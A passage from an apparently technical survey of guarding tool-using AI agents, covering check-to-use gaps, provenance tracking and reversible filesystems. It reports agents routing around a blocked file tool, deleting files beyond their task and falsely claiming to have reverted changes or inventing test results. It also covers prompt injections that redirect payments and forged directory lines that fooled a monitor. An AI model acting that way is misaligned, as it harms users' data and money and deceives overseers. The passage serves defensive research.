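The facts may change while a draft awaits approval, so Zhu and Wang require the server to repeat the whole comparison just before acting, although they did not test this step. This still leaves a brief gap between the check and the action. Security researchers call this check-to-use gap TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use".

A conditional write closes the gap for a single object by making the check part of the write. Suppose an agent has to change the date in a launch plan:

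1. The agent reads the plan. The server returns the text and its version number, 7, which the harness records.
2. The agent prepares the edit.
3. Meanwhile a colleague saves a different change, and the plan becomes version 8.
4. The harness sends the agent's edit with a condition: write this only if the plan is still version 7.
5. The server checks the number and writes in one indivisible step. Because the number is now 8, it writes nothing and returns an error.
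6. The agent reads version 8 and works out whether its edit still makes sense.

Without the condition, the edit would have erased the colleague's change, and the server would have reported success. Many services already support such conditions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists the If-Match header for web servers, resource versions in Kubernetes (software that manages applications across many machines) and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database.

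A version number changes with every edit, including harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a data snapshot that has passed validation and is ready for promotion. Adding an audit entry changes the snapshot's version but leaves it fit to promote, while a failed validation changes the version and makes the snapshot unfit. They compared several conditions on sixteen operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting jobs, deleting files and granting roles, while a second program altered the data at the worst possible moment. Each method had 3,520 trials. The alteration made the action unsafe in 1,600 of them and was harmless in another 1,600, and nothing changed in the remaining 320.

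| Condition for writing | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Blocked, share of harmless alterations | Safe completions, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then an unconditional write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| The relevant facts still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

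The 80% depends on the mix of trials. The version check blocked every harmless alteration to the record itself and none of those elsewhere.

Checking the relevant facts covers only the facts that somebody thought to list, so its advantage is less clear than it looks. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards missing from the lists, such as an expired approval or a new reference to a file due for deletion. The check on facts let all five through every time, while the version check stopped the three that changed the record. To handle the new reference, Zheng and colleagues had to make the deletion and the program that adds references take the same lock, so that neither could act while the other was working. Searching for references as part of the deletion was not enough when deleting the file and adding a reference overlapped.

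Safety also depends on whether the model or the harness keeps the version number. When the check used the number the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, but none did when it used the number the harness had recorded. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. In the launch plan example, a model that wrote 8 by mistake would pass the check only if the colleague's edit had made the plan version 8, which is the case the check is meant to catch. Models that copied the number accurately rarely had this problem, but keeping the number in the harness removes it and adds almost no overhead.

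The error message affected what the agent did next. Agents that learned only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of blocks. Agents that learned which condition had failed, and its current value, did so after 1.6%. The condition would also block these repeated attempts, but each one wastes time.

The 45.5% figure for a separate check is a worst case. When the second program made its changes at random times, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe if the check came just before the write. Without any check, up to 66.0% of attempted writes were unsafe. Most of the practical benefit therefore comes from checking just before writing, and the conditional write prevents the remaining unsafe writes.

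### The gap between tool calls

The problem is older than AI agents. A Unix program might check that a user has permission to write to a file and then open the file by name, but by then the name may point to a different file. The gap between the check and the action is longer for an agent because the model has to read the result of the check and generate the next call. The check and the action may also involve different systems, so a single conditional write cannot cover both. For example, an agent may read an invoice in an email and then pay it through a bank.

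Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark for such sequences from AgentDojo's tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work. They removed the prompt injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They marked a task as vulnerable if an early call read something and a later call assumed that it had not changed, and 56 of the 66 met this definition. A change between the two calls could cause an error in these tasks, but the label does not measure how often that would happen.

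They tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model:

- Prompt rewriting. A model rewrote the user's request to encourage fresh checks and self-contained actions. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- A state monitor. GPT-4o read the descriptions of the tools and judged, for every ordered pair, whether the first could be a check that the second relied on. Lilienthal and Hong turned these judgements into a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another with each tool call. If the next call would lead to a forbidden state, the system stops and alerts the user. The monitor caught 25% of vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, and 14% in those the agent actually planned.
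- Fusing tools. The system replaced a risky pair of tools with one tool that does both jobs. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three of the 66 tasks. The starting figure is puzzlingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The monitor may have done the counting, since 14% of 56 tasks is about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, most of the vulnerable trajectories were never counted, and the fall from 12% to 8% is weak evidence about them.

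Fusing the tools clearly had the largest effect, but it saves time by skipping the step in which the model would have interpreted the first result. A fused tool therefore suits a fixed sequence, such as looking up a channel and posting to it, but not a task in which the model has to read a message before deciding whether to act.

Lilienthal and Hong say the monitor did poorly because it relied on tool descriptions, whereas their own labels took the request and the plan into account. Knowing that one tool reads and another writes is not enough to tell whether both act on the same object.

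### When the page changes before the click

Agents that operate a screen have a similar gap within a single action. The agent takes a screenshot, the model picks where to click, and the click arrives seconds later. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this delay on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23.

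Web pages often change in that time. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can load over the spot that an agent has chosen to click. They write $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ for the element or value that an action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$. If $s_c$ is the state when the agent looked and $s_u$ the state when it acts, the action has gone astray when

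$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

The command is the same in both states, but it reaches a different object.

They tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A rotating banner shows advertisement B where A was | 7 of 10 |
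| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood layout changes select an element of the page, such as a button, instead of a position on the screen. If the element moves, the click follows it, and if it disappears, the action usually fails without hitting anything else. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed like the agents that see only screenshots. Selecting an element does not help with the ticket, because the agent presses the right button when the user's condition no longer holds. This error has the same cause as a misdirected action, though strictly it is not one.

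As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues monitor the page while the model is working, using two built-in browser functions that detect changes to the page's content and to the sizes of its elements. Just before the click, software checks whether they have detected any changes. If they have, it cancels the click and alerts the user; otherwise the click goes ahead. On one agent that had failed in all 14 cases, this prevented every failure over ten runs of each case and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the prompt about pages changing made no measurable difference.

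About 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. When the researchers timed page changes to fall in that interval, they succeeded in only 2 or 3 of 1,000 runs. Changes that the software cannot observe are a bigger weakness. Xu found that a check based on screenshots missed nearly all invisible changes to the page. The method of Jiang and colleagues, which tracks the page's structure, can detect some of these.

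The zero failures show that errors were prevented, not that tasks were completed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that many sites constantly change in harmless ways, such as refreshing advertisements, and that these changes can cause needless interruptions. On a page with live share prices, the agent might almost never get to act. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem with version checks, but harmless changes are more frequent on web pages.

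Updating the action can work better than cancelling it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, asked an agent to click a moving balloon. The agent chose the right spot for the image it had seen, but at the higher speeds it missed every time. When software replaced the coordinates with the balloon's latest observed position just before the click, success at those speeds rose to 100%, although the model took as long as before. The same method handled an expiring login code by typing the new one. Their controller keeps an action that is still valid, updates it if only the position or value is out of date, and asks the model again if the action itself no longer makes sense. However, the test used only one balloon. On a page with several similar buttons, the software would have to identify the one the agent had meant, and could get it wrong.

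Jiang and colleagues would prefer a change to browsers themselves. An agent would submit a click with a condition on, for example, the button's identity or position, and the browser would perform the click only if the condition still held. This would be a conditional write for web pages, which browsers don't currently offer.

### Other routes and wrong intentions

Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents and found that their path checks were built into individual tools, so a file write that one tool blocked could still be made through another. With one of the agents, the model used another tool in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

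Checks for outdated reads had the same weakness. Only one of the three agents, Claude Code, had a file tool that rejected writes based on an outdated read, and writing by another route bypassed that check too. In all 99 valid runs with a real model, the model still preserved the other person's edit, either by rereading the file or by adding to it without replacing anything. All 99 runs used the same model, though, and the software would not have stopped a different one from overwriting the edit.

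Dropping the guarded tools can also save money. Fan and colleagues found that models skilled at using a command line can work effectively with that alone, at substantially lower cost. But this cheaper setup removes the file tools, which contained their read-before-write check. Developers can save the money and still have a guard by placing it below all the tools, in the operating system or in the service that manages the data. For example, a token that covers only staging will be rejected on a production volume, whichever tool sends it.

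Even a guard that covers every route cannot detect whether the agent has chosen the right object. If an agent may email anyone in the company, its permissions allow a message to the wrong Alex. An edit to the wrong launch plan succeeds if that plan has not changed since the agent read it. In the experiment modelled on the SaaStr deletion, the tests needed the project's database, so a credential limited to that database would still have let them erase the live records. Zhu and Wang explicitly leave open whether the server's record of the user's intention is correct. If that record names the wrong customer, a call on that customer's account will match it.

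Narrower permissions reduce the number of wrong objects an agent can act on, but somebody has to decide what the permissions cover. For example, a capability to email only Alex Chen prevents a message to Alex Kumar, but whoever issues the capability must already know which Alex the user meant.

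## The view that the origin of each argument should be traced

A permission to email colleagues doesn't restrict where the agent gets an address. The address could have come from the company directory, the user's request or a stranger's email, or the model could have made it up. On this view, an agent should act on a target only if the target's identifier came from a source authorized to supply it. For example, the agent may use an address for Alex Chen from the company directory, but not one from an incoming email, however plausible it looks.

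### One payment, two origins

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two banking runs that make the same three tool calls. Both runs come from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks.

| Call | Ordinary run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | A supplier's invoice | A planted instruction to "pay the March difference" |
| Look up past transactions | History includes the supplier's account number | The same history |
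| Send money | To the supplier's account | To an account number that appears only in the email |

The last call is a well-formed transfer in both runs, so a check has to look at the history to tell them apart.

A provenance graph is one way to record that history. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses one whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls. For each argument of a call, the graph stores its value, the earlier nodes that supplied it, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. Each tool that reads data is also labeled as trusted if the operator's own system controls that data, like a list of saved contacts, or untrusted if outsiders can write to it, like an inbox.

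Here is how a check would follow the supplier's account number through such a graph:

1. The transaction lookup returns the number in a field that names a past recipient.
2. The agent copies it into the transfer, and the graph gains an edge from the lookup to the transfer's recipient argument.
3. Before the transfer runs, the check follows the edge back, finds a trusted source and allows the call.

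In the attacked run, the edge from the recipient argument leads back to the inbox. The lookup also ran, but its result does not contain the attacker's number, so the check blocks the transfer.

Kekatos and colleagues write the condition for raising an alarm as

$$\text{transfer}(p) \wedge \neg \blacklozenge\, \text{known}(p)$$

where $\blacklozenge$ means "at some earlier point". The alarm goes off if money is about to go to payee $p$ and $p$ has not yet appeared in the account data as a sender or recipient.

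### How much the origin adds

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules on recorded runs rather than live agents. They used AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless on their own.

They started with five rules that ignore origins. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, because the user speaks once at the start and never again. In practice the rules therefore flag every risky action, and the results depend on which tools count as risky. Kekatos and colleagues tried four classifications:

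| How tools are classified | AgentDojo attacks detected | AgentDojo benign runs flagged | STAC attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the tool's name | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Keywords, replaced by hand labels for 54 tools | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, with the hand labels added | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Keywords, ignoring tools that fit several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

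The AgentDojo figures come from 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o and 123 benign runs. STAC has no benign runs. On AgentDojo, the classifications that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms. The problem was worst in banking, where the keyword version flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs. A banking agent's ordinary work is moving money, so a rule based only on the type of action can hardly avoid flagging benign runs.

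Asking where the payee came from helped. The payment rule on its own had flagged 11 of 25 benign banking runs, and with the condition above it flagged 6. Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The benign samples are small, but the effect also appears in 700 benign banking runs pooled across models, where the condition removed 75 false alarms. (It could not have added any, since it only narrows the original rule.)

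The rule's remaining weakness is that it cannot distinguish a legitimate first payment to a supplier from the attack, because in both cases the account number is not in the transaction history.

### Labels that follow the data

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply the older idea of information-flow control to agents, and later systems build on them or are compared with them. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), groups the two as defences that track how untrusted data spreads. According to Sequeira and Iqbal, CaMeL works out the expected steps and data flows from the user's request, then enforces them with two separate language models and capability checks. They describe FIDES as attaching confidentiality and integrity labels to data and enforcing rules about where labelled data may go.

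The labels have to survive when an agent combines several sources. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give each value a sensitivity level $s$, a set of categories $C$ (such as "credentials") and a trust flag $t$, and combine two labels like this:

$$s = \max(s_1, s_2), \qquad C = C_1 \cup C_2, \qquad t = t_1 \wedge t_2$$

When an agent combines two inputs, the result is as sensitive as the more sensitive input, and it is trusted only if both inputs are. If an agent writes a summary from the user's private notes and a public web page, the summary is private and untrusted. An agent therefore can't make an attacker's address trusted by copying it into a document it writes.

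Strict designs of this kind can block a lot of legitimate work. In Sequeira and Iqbal's comparison, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs. Its runs averaged 26.6 seconds, compared with 4.3 for their own system. Because they were testing a competitor, the exact gap should be treated with some caution.

### Learning which origins are normal

Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and Iqbal's system, tries to avoid this cost by learning from recorded runs which origins are usual for which actions. An action goes through up to three layers:

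1. A classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious from 17 features of the provenance graph, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted tools. It allows the action below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards, and passes on anything in between. Another version replaces the classifier with rules that combine eleven fixed tests.
2. An allowlist holds combinations of tool, argument and value from earlier legitimate runs, for things like recipients and account numbers. The action goes ahead if its values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
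3. A language model compares whatever is left with the user's request.

Unlike an ordinary list of approved recipients, the allowlist also takes into account where an address came from. Sequeira and Iqbal give the example of lily.white@gmail.com, which is a legitimate recipient in some workspace tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. An ordinary list must either include Lily and allow the attack or exclude her and break the legitimate tasks. In the attack, the user asked only to delete a calendar event, and Lily's address comes from an untrusted tool result. Its presence on the list is therefore not enough to approve the action, which goes to the language model and is blocked because the user did not ask to email anyone.

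The headline result is that Agent-Sentry allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. Sequeira and Iqbal got these figures by fitting the rule-based version to every run and then testing it on the same runs. The held-out results are a better guide:

| Version | Tested on | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
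| Rules | Held-out AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Classifier | Held-out AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Rules | Held-out runs from a larger generated set | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Classifier | Held-out runs from a larger generated set | 96.4% | 96.8% |

The classifier needs more data than the original benchmarks provide, with only 126 legitimate runs between them. But data was not the only problem. When Sequeira and Iqbal trained the classifier on their whole generated set, which has 3,299 legitimate runs, and tested it on the original tasks, it allowed just 64.4% of legitimate runs. The original tasks contain requests like "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", where the account number comes entirely from a file that an outsider could have written. Most of the generated requests name at least one sensitive detail, so a classifier trained on them treats a value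 found only in an untrusted file as a sign of attack. Sequeira and Iqbal consider the generated requests more realistic. Even so, people do ask assistants to pay an attached invoice, and a learned baseline will handle that badly unless its training runs include it. (It also has to cope with an agent that does the same task differently each time, which a later section covers.)

Without the other two layers, the language model performed close to the full system when its prompt was carefully tuned, allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks in the generated set. With an untuned prompt, these figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The provenance layers may therefore matter less for accuracy than for speed and for reducing dependence on the prompt's wording. The full system called the language model for 3.1% of actions and added about 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds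 when the model judged every action.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Agent-Sentry explicitly excludes ambiguous requests from its scope, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. This leaves out much of the problem, because most of the real-world harm in the incident catalogue described earlier involved no attacker.

ProvenanceGuard is built for these cases. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, have a language model make three checks before any call that changes something:

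1. The tool must be relevant to the step the agent says it is working on.
2. Each argument that should come from the context must have evidence there. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
3. No other action may be equally well supported. The model looks for alternatives without seeing the proposed action, so that it doesn't simply find reasons to agree.

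If a check fails, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call, and the agent can ask the user. The condition on arguments is

$$\forall (p, v) \in a \;\; \exists e \in E(q, h): \text{DerivedFrom}(p, v, e)$$

Here $a$ is the set of arguments to check, each with a name $p$ and a value $v$, and $E(q,h)$ is the evidence in the user's request $q$ and the history of earlier calls $h$. The evidence can support a value without literally containing it. For example, a payment of $1,700 is supported if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, but a payment of $300 is not supported if the user wrote $30.

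She and colleagues compared this with a language model that judged each action in one go, averaging over 11 models:

| Runs | Measure | Single judgement | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 with a misaligned action, mostly from unclear requests | Missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| 62 with a wrong action on office tasks | Missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| 326 without a wrong action on office tasks | Interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |
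| 34 that people had judged aligned | Interrupted | 10.9% | 14.5% |

The gain is largest for unclear requests, where the search for alternatives has a similar function to the confidence gate described earlier. On the office tasks, where the errors are more varied, the result depends heavily on the model. ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3% of the wrong actions with Gemini 3 Flash and 51.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. She and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in needless interruptions on the 34 aligned runs, but warn that they could easily have missed one in a sample this small. The checks took 3.6 model calls and cost about 1.1 cents per case.

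ProvenanceGuard checks whether a value has an origin, but not whether the source was entitled to supply it. An account number in a stranger's email counts as evidence because it appears in the result of an earlier call. This is reasonable for catching honest mistakes, which is all that She and colleagues set out to do, but it would not stop the attacked payment above. ProvenanceGuard also starts from the agent's own statement of what it is doing, so a well-supported call can still be wrong if the agent has misunderstood the task.

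### Checks without a language model

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the decision without using any language model. It adds software to the harness that records a fingerprint of each 12-character piece of text an agent reads, along with the text's source. When a later call would send data out or change something protected, the software checks the call's arguments for the same pieces.

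It separately checks who authorised the call. An approval counts only if the harness itself recorded it, and it covers one exact combination of tool and arguments. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If the agent changes the recipient, it needs a new approval.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a refund task. The user asked the agent to process two refunds if a standing authorisation existed, and otherwise to ask. An attacker had planted a note in the agent's memory claiming that the user had approved such refunds indefinitely. With no tools allowed in advance, AGATE denied the refund because a sentence in a file cannot create an approval. If an operator had already allowed the refund tool for general use, only the data check would have remained as protection.

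The data check made mistakes in both directions. In a mailbox task, it denied a call, but the agent then rewrote the arguments and successfully called the simulated tool for permanent deletion. The check also denied calls in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight denials, five were for legitimate reuse of text and two were false matches on file names. Messages with several recipients expose another gap, because a pre-authorisation for one address can match a message that also goes to others.

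AGATE's overall protection is hard to judge because the experiments measured denials, not prevented attacks, and the comparison between enforcing and only recording used different harnesses.

### A lookup rule with a verified core

Agenra replaces text matching with a rule about one particular lookup. Suppose the user wants to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once, and the agent doesn't yet know Alice's address. Before the agent starts, the application installs a policy with an empty slot for the address. The policy names the only lookup that may fill it, including the tool, its exact arguments and the field of the result:

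1. Until the lookup succeeds, the slot is empty and the agent cannot send the report to anyone.
2. The directory returns alice@example.org, and the monitor stores it in the slot.
3. When the agent proposes an email, the monitor compares the recipient with the stored address. It also checks that the text is public and came from the tool that removes private fields.
4. If everything matches, the monitor counts the one permitted send as used and then calls the email tool. A failed attempt still counts, so the agent can't send the report twice by retrying.

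An email that looks like a directory entry cannot fill the slot, because it did not come from the named lookup. If a repeated lookup returns a different address, the monitor closes the slot for the rest of the task.

The origin rule for the text works backwards through the record. A value qualifies if the required tool produced it, or if an operation that the policy lists as preserving origin produced it from a single qualifying value. Identical text from another tool does not qualify. Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the monitor's check agrees exactly with this definition. The monitor runs the same functions that the proofs cover. The proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time. They do not cover the tools or the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools.

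Lean also checks changes to a policy, which can have unexpected effects on targets. Suppose an agent may delete A and B once each, and its policy lists the permission for B before the one for A. If someone widens the permission for B to cover either object, deleting A first uses up that permission. The agent can then delete A again, but not B. Of 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote, the checks certified all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change isn't necessarily safe, since raising the limit to two sends also keeps every workflow.

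### Forged and self-reported origins

All these checks depend on a record that an attacker may be able to write to. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on their own rules by taking recorded attacks that the rules had caught and adding one line to each that named the attacker's account or address. When the line looked like a directory entry, the attacker passed as a known recipient in 94.0% of 403 banking attacks and 99.0% of 203 email attacks. The same information in ordinary prose had no effect, because the monitor looked only for structured fields.

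Accepting only tool results did not solve the problem, because the planted line could be disguised as a tool result. The rule blocked every planted line once it accepted a value only from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made. This condition did not change detection or false alarms on the original recordings, so the two versions of the rule perform differently only under attack.

The condition still needs a list of which lookups count, because reading the inbox is also a call the agent makes, and the result may contain an email laid out like a directory entry. Agenra deals with this by naming the lookup and the field in advance. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not help if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that handles it.

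Agent-Sentry has a different problem, because it relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. A confused or manipulated model could label an address from an email as coming from the user. The system therefore checks whether the value appears in the source the agent named, and also searches the untrusted text for it. Sequeira and Iqbal say that these checks reduce the dependence on self-reporting but don't remove it. A harness that records the sources itself, as AGATE's and Agenra's do, is more reliable where developers can build one.

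### The right source with the wrong answer

A trusted directory can be out of date, or an attacker may have changed it. Shivakumar and colleagues accept that their monitor would then follow its rule correctly and still send the report to the wrong address. They say Agenra does not guarantee that the directory is accurate.

As a partial remedy, Agenra can allow a second lookup just before sending and close the slot if the two answers differ, but this catches only errors that appear between the two lookups. Kekatos and colleagues propose another partial remedy, which is to require explicit confirmation for any new payee and tie each approval to the exact payee and amount. They could not test this because the recordings lack the necessary information. Confirmation would again burden the user with questions, but only about new payees.

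The directory can also return the correct address for the wrong person. Agenra's policy specifies a lookup for Alice, so somebody has already decided who Alice is. If an application turned "email Alex" into a lookup for Alex Kumar when the user meant Alex Chen, tracing the address to the directory would not reveal the mistake.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The report task shows how easily a policy can leave something out, even when the monitor enforces it correctly. The original policy required public text, Alice's address and a single send, so the agent could send Alice any public text. Shivakumar and colleagues added the rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields, but an agent could still run an attacker's text through that tool and send the result. A further rule, that the tool's input must be the private report, closed this gap without blocking any of the six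 legitimate ways of doing the task.

Agenra comes with a program that searches for forbidden sequences of calls up to a chosen length, which can reveal such gaps before an agent finds them. Someone still has to define what is forbidden. Sequeira and Iqbal learn the rules from recorded runs, since writing a policy by hand for every agent does not scale well. But learned rules have gaps too, and the rule-based version of Agent-Sentry allows any action that none of its patterns applies to.

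People also write rules that don't do what they intended. Kekatos and colleagues included "ack" among the words that identify an approval, to match tools that acknowledge something. It also matched the end of "slack", so inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and kept the rules from firing for the rest of the run. Fixing this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

### An origin is not a reason

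Suppose a planted email says "forward this to Lily", and the agent finds Lily's address in the user's contacts. The address has a trustworthy origin, but the user never asked for the email to be forwarded. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the general point in their survey that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry* (a different system from Agent-Sentry), argue that observing a run cannot establish which source an action depends on, because an agent could send the same email as a natural next step in the user's task or because a document instructed it to. They propose testing this by experiment. Just before the agent acts, the system restores a saved copy of the agent's state and has the model choose its next action again, with the user's request unchanged but any instructions removed from the suspicious content. The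 actions chosen in these trials are not carried out. If the model no longer chooses the original action, that action depended on the removed instructions, so the system cleans the content and lets the agent continue. In tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, agents completed 76.1% of their tasks while under attack, and the false alarm rate on benign runs ranged from about 2% to 5%.

This answers the objection for planted instructions but not for the agent's own mistakes. If the agent picks the wrong Alex from the directory, there is no instruction to remove, and the model would probably choose the same address again. ProvenanceGuard's search for equally plausible alternatives is more likely to detect that a second Alex would fit.

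Tracing the origin of arguments would have been only partly useful in the database deletions described at the start. The PocketOS agent took its token from a file unrelated to its task, which a rule about the origin of credentials could have caught. Tracing the volume's identifier is less promising, because if the identifier came from Railway's own list of volumes, it came from the most authoritative source possible. In the SaaStr experiment, the command that wiped the records named no database, so there was no origin to trace.

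## The view that effects should be checked and kept reversible

In the simulation based on the SaaStr deletion, the target was not clear from the agent's command, but the loss of production records was easy to observe. On this view, neither users nor agents can reliably foresee what a command will touch, so software should track what the command changes and keep those changes provisional until someone accepts them. This works the same way whether the agent misread the request, guessed an identifier or ran a script without knowing its contents. However, the software must be able to hold back or undo the effect, and someone still has to recognise that it is unwanted.

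### Damage that agents did not notice

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels and refined the definitions.

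Of the reports, 207 described confirmed harm or a working attack. Of these, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where a report showed how the agent reacted, in 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It acknowledged the harm in 21% and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a permanent loss.

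People post about striking failures, so these shares reflect reported damage, not how often agents cause it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 547 confirmed failures from GitHub, 170 of which involved data loss. The two collections probably overlap. In one case, a user had told the agent only to add code, but it changed a configuration file and then falsely reported that it had reverted the change.

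Benchmarks give a better idea of frequency. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents small jobs in copies of 115 real software projects and compared the files before and after. Agents changed unrelated files in 0 to 21.5% of runs when the job was to move a function or delete a file, depending on the agent and model. They deleted files the task did not require them to delete in 3.5 to 24%. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 8% and 12%. Some of these were misdirected actions in the strict sense. Agents asked to find and remove the one file that did not belong in a folder skipped the analysis that would have identified it and removed the wrong one. All the models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

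In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks and judged safety from the commands each agent ran and the state it left the project in. They excluded runs in which the agent made no progress. Of the remaining runs, 68.3% caused harm when the request was reasonable and nobody had planted anything hostile, and 82.5% caused harm when the project's own files contained warnings.

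Those rates are probably too high. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) corrected false positives in the scoring and reran 682 of the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of them, compared with about 69% of all its runs in the original test. GLM-5.3-Flash, a newer model, caused harm in 19.7%.

In the original results, in 9% of the harmful runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the safest model tested, the agent recognised the danger and stopped only after it had done the damage. This favours keeping changes provisional, because stopping at that point would then have prevented the damage.

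### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It takes its name from "YOLO mode", a setting that lets an agent run every command without asking.

1. The agent runs a command as usual. If the command writes to an existing file, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and changes the copy. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS only marks the path as absent. The original stays where it was, although the agent now sees the file as changed or gone.
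2. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, modified, renamed or deleted.
3. The agent reads the list. If something looks wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes as well, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net result and either commits it to the real files or discards it. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

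Reading a file cannot be undone once the agent has seen, for example, a password in it. When a command tries to open a file in a protected location, YoloFS therefore pauses the command and asks the user, showing the path and the operation. The user can turn the answer into a rule. Because the rule covers the path and not the wording of a command, it applies to any program that tries to open the file.

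### A deletion that reaches too far

In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a Unix shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. Here is the same mistake with invented details. Maria's home directory, `/home/maria`, holds 48,000 files. Inside it is her project folder, `shop`, which contains the stray file named "~". The agent runs `rm -rf ~`.

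The shell replaces the tilde with `/home/maria` before starting `rm`, so `rm` receives a valid path to a directory that Maria owns. On an ordinary filesystem, it deletes all 48,000 files without printing a message. If the agent then checks whether the stray file is gone, the check passes, because the file was in that directory.

Let $W$ be the set of files that Maria wanted to delete and $D$ the set that the command deleted. Checking that the task is complete tests only whether

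$$W \subseteq D$$

A check on effects also requires that

$$D \setminus W = \varnothing$$

which means that nothing outside $W$ has gone. Here $W$ contains one file and $D$ contains 48,000, so 47,999 deletions are unwanted.

YoloFS would normally ask Maria before the command touched her home directory outside the project. If she had already allowed that, the command would mark the files as absent, and the agent would receive a list of deletions that included her documents and photographs as well as the project. The agent could return to the previous snapshot, where every file would still be in place, and run `rm './~'`, which deletes only the stray file.

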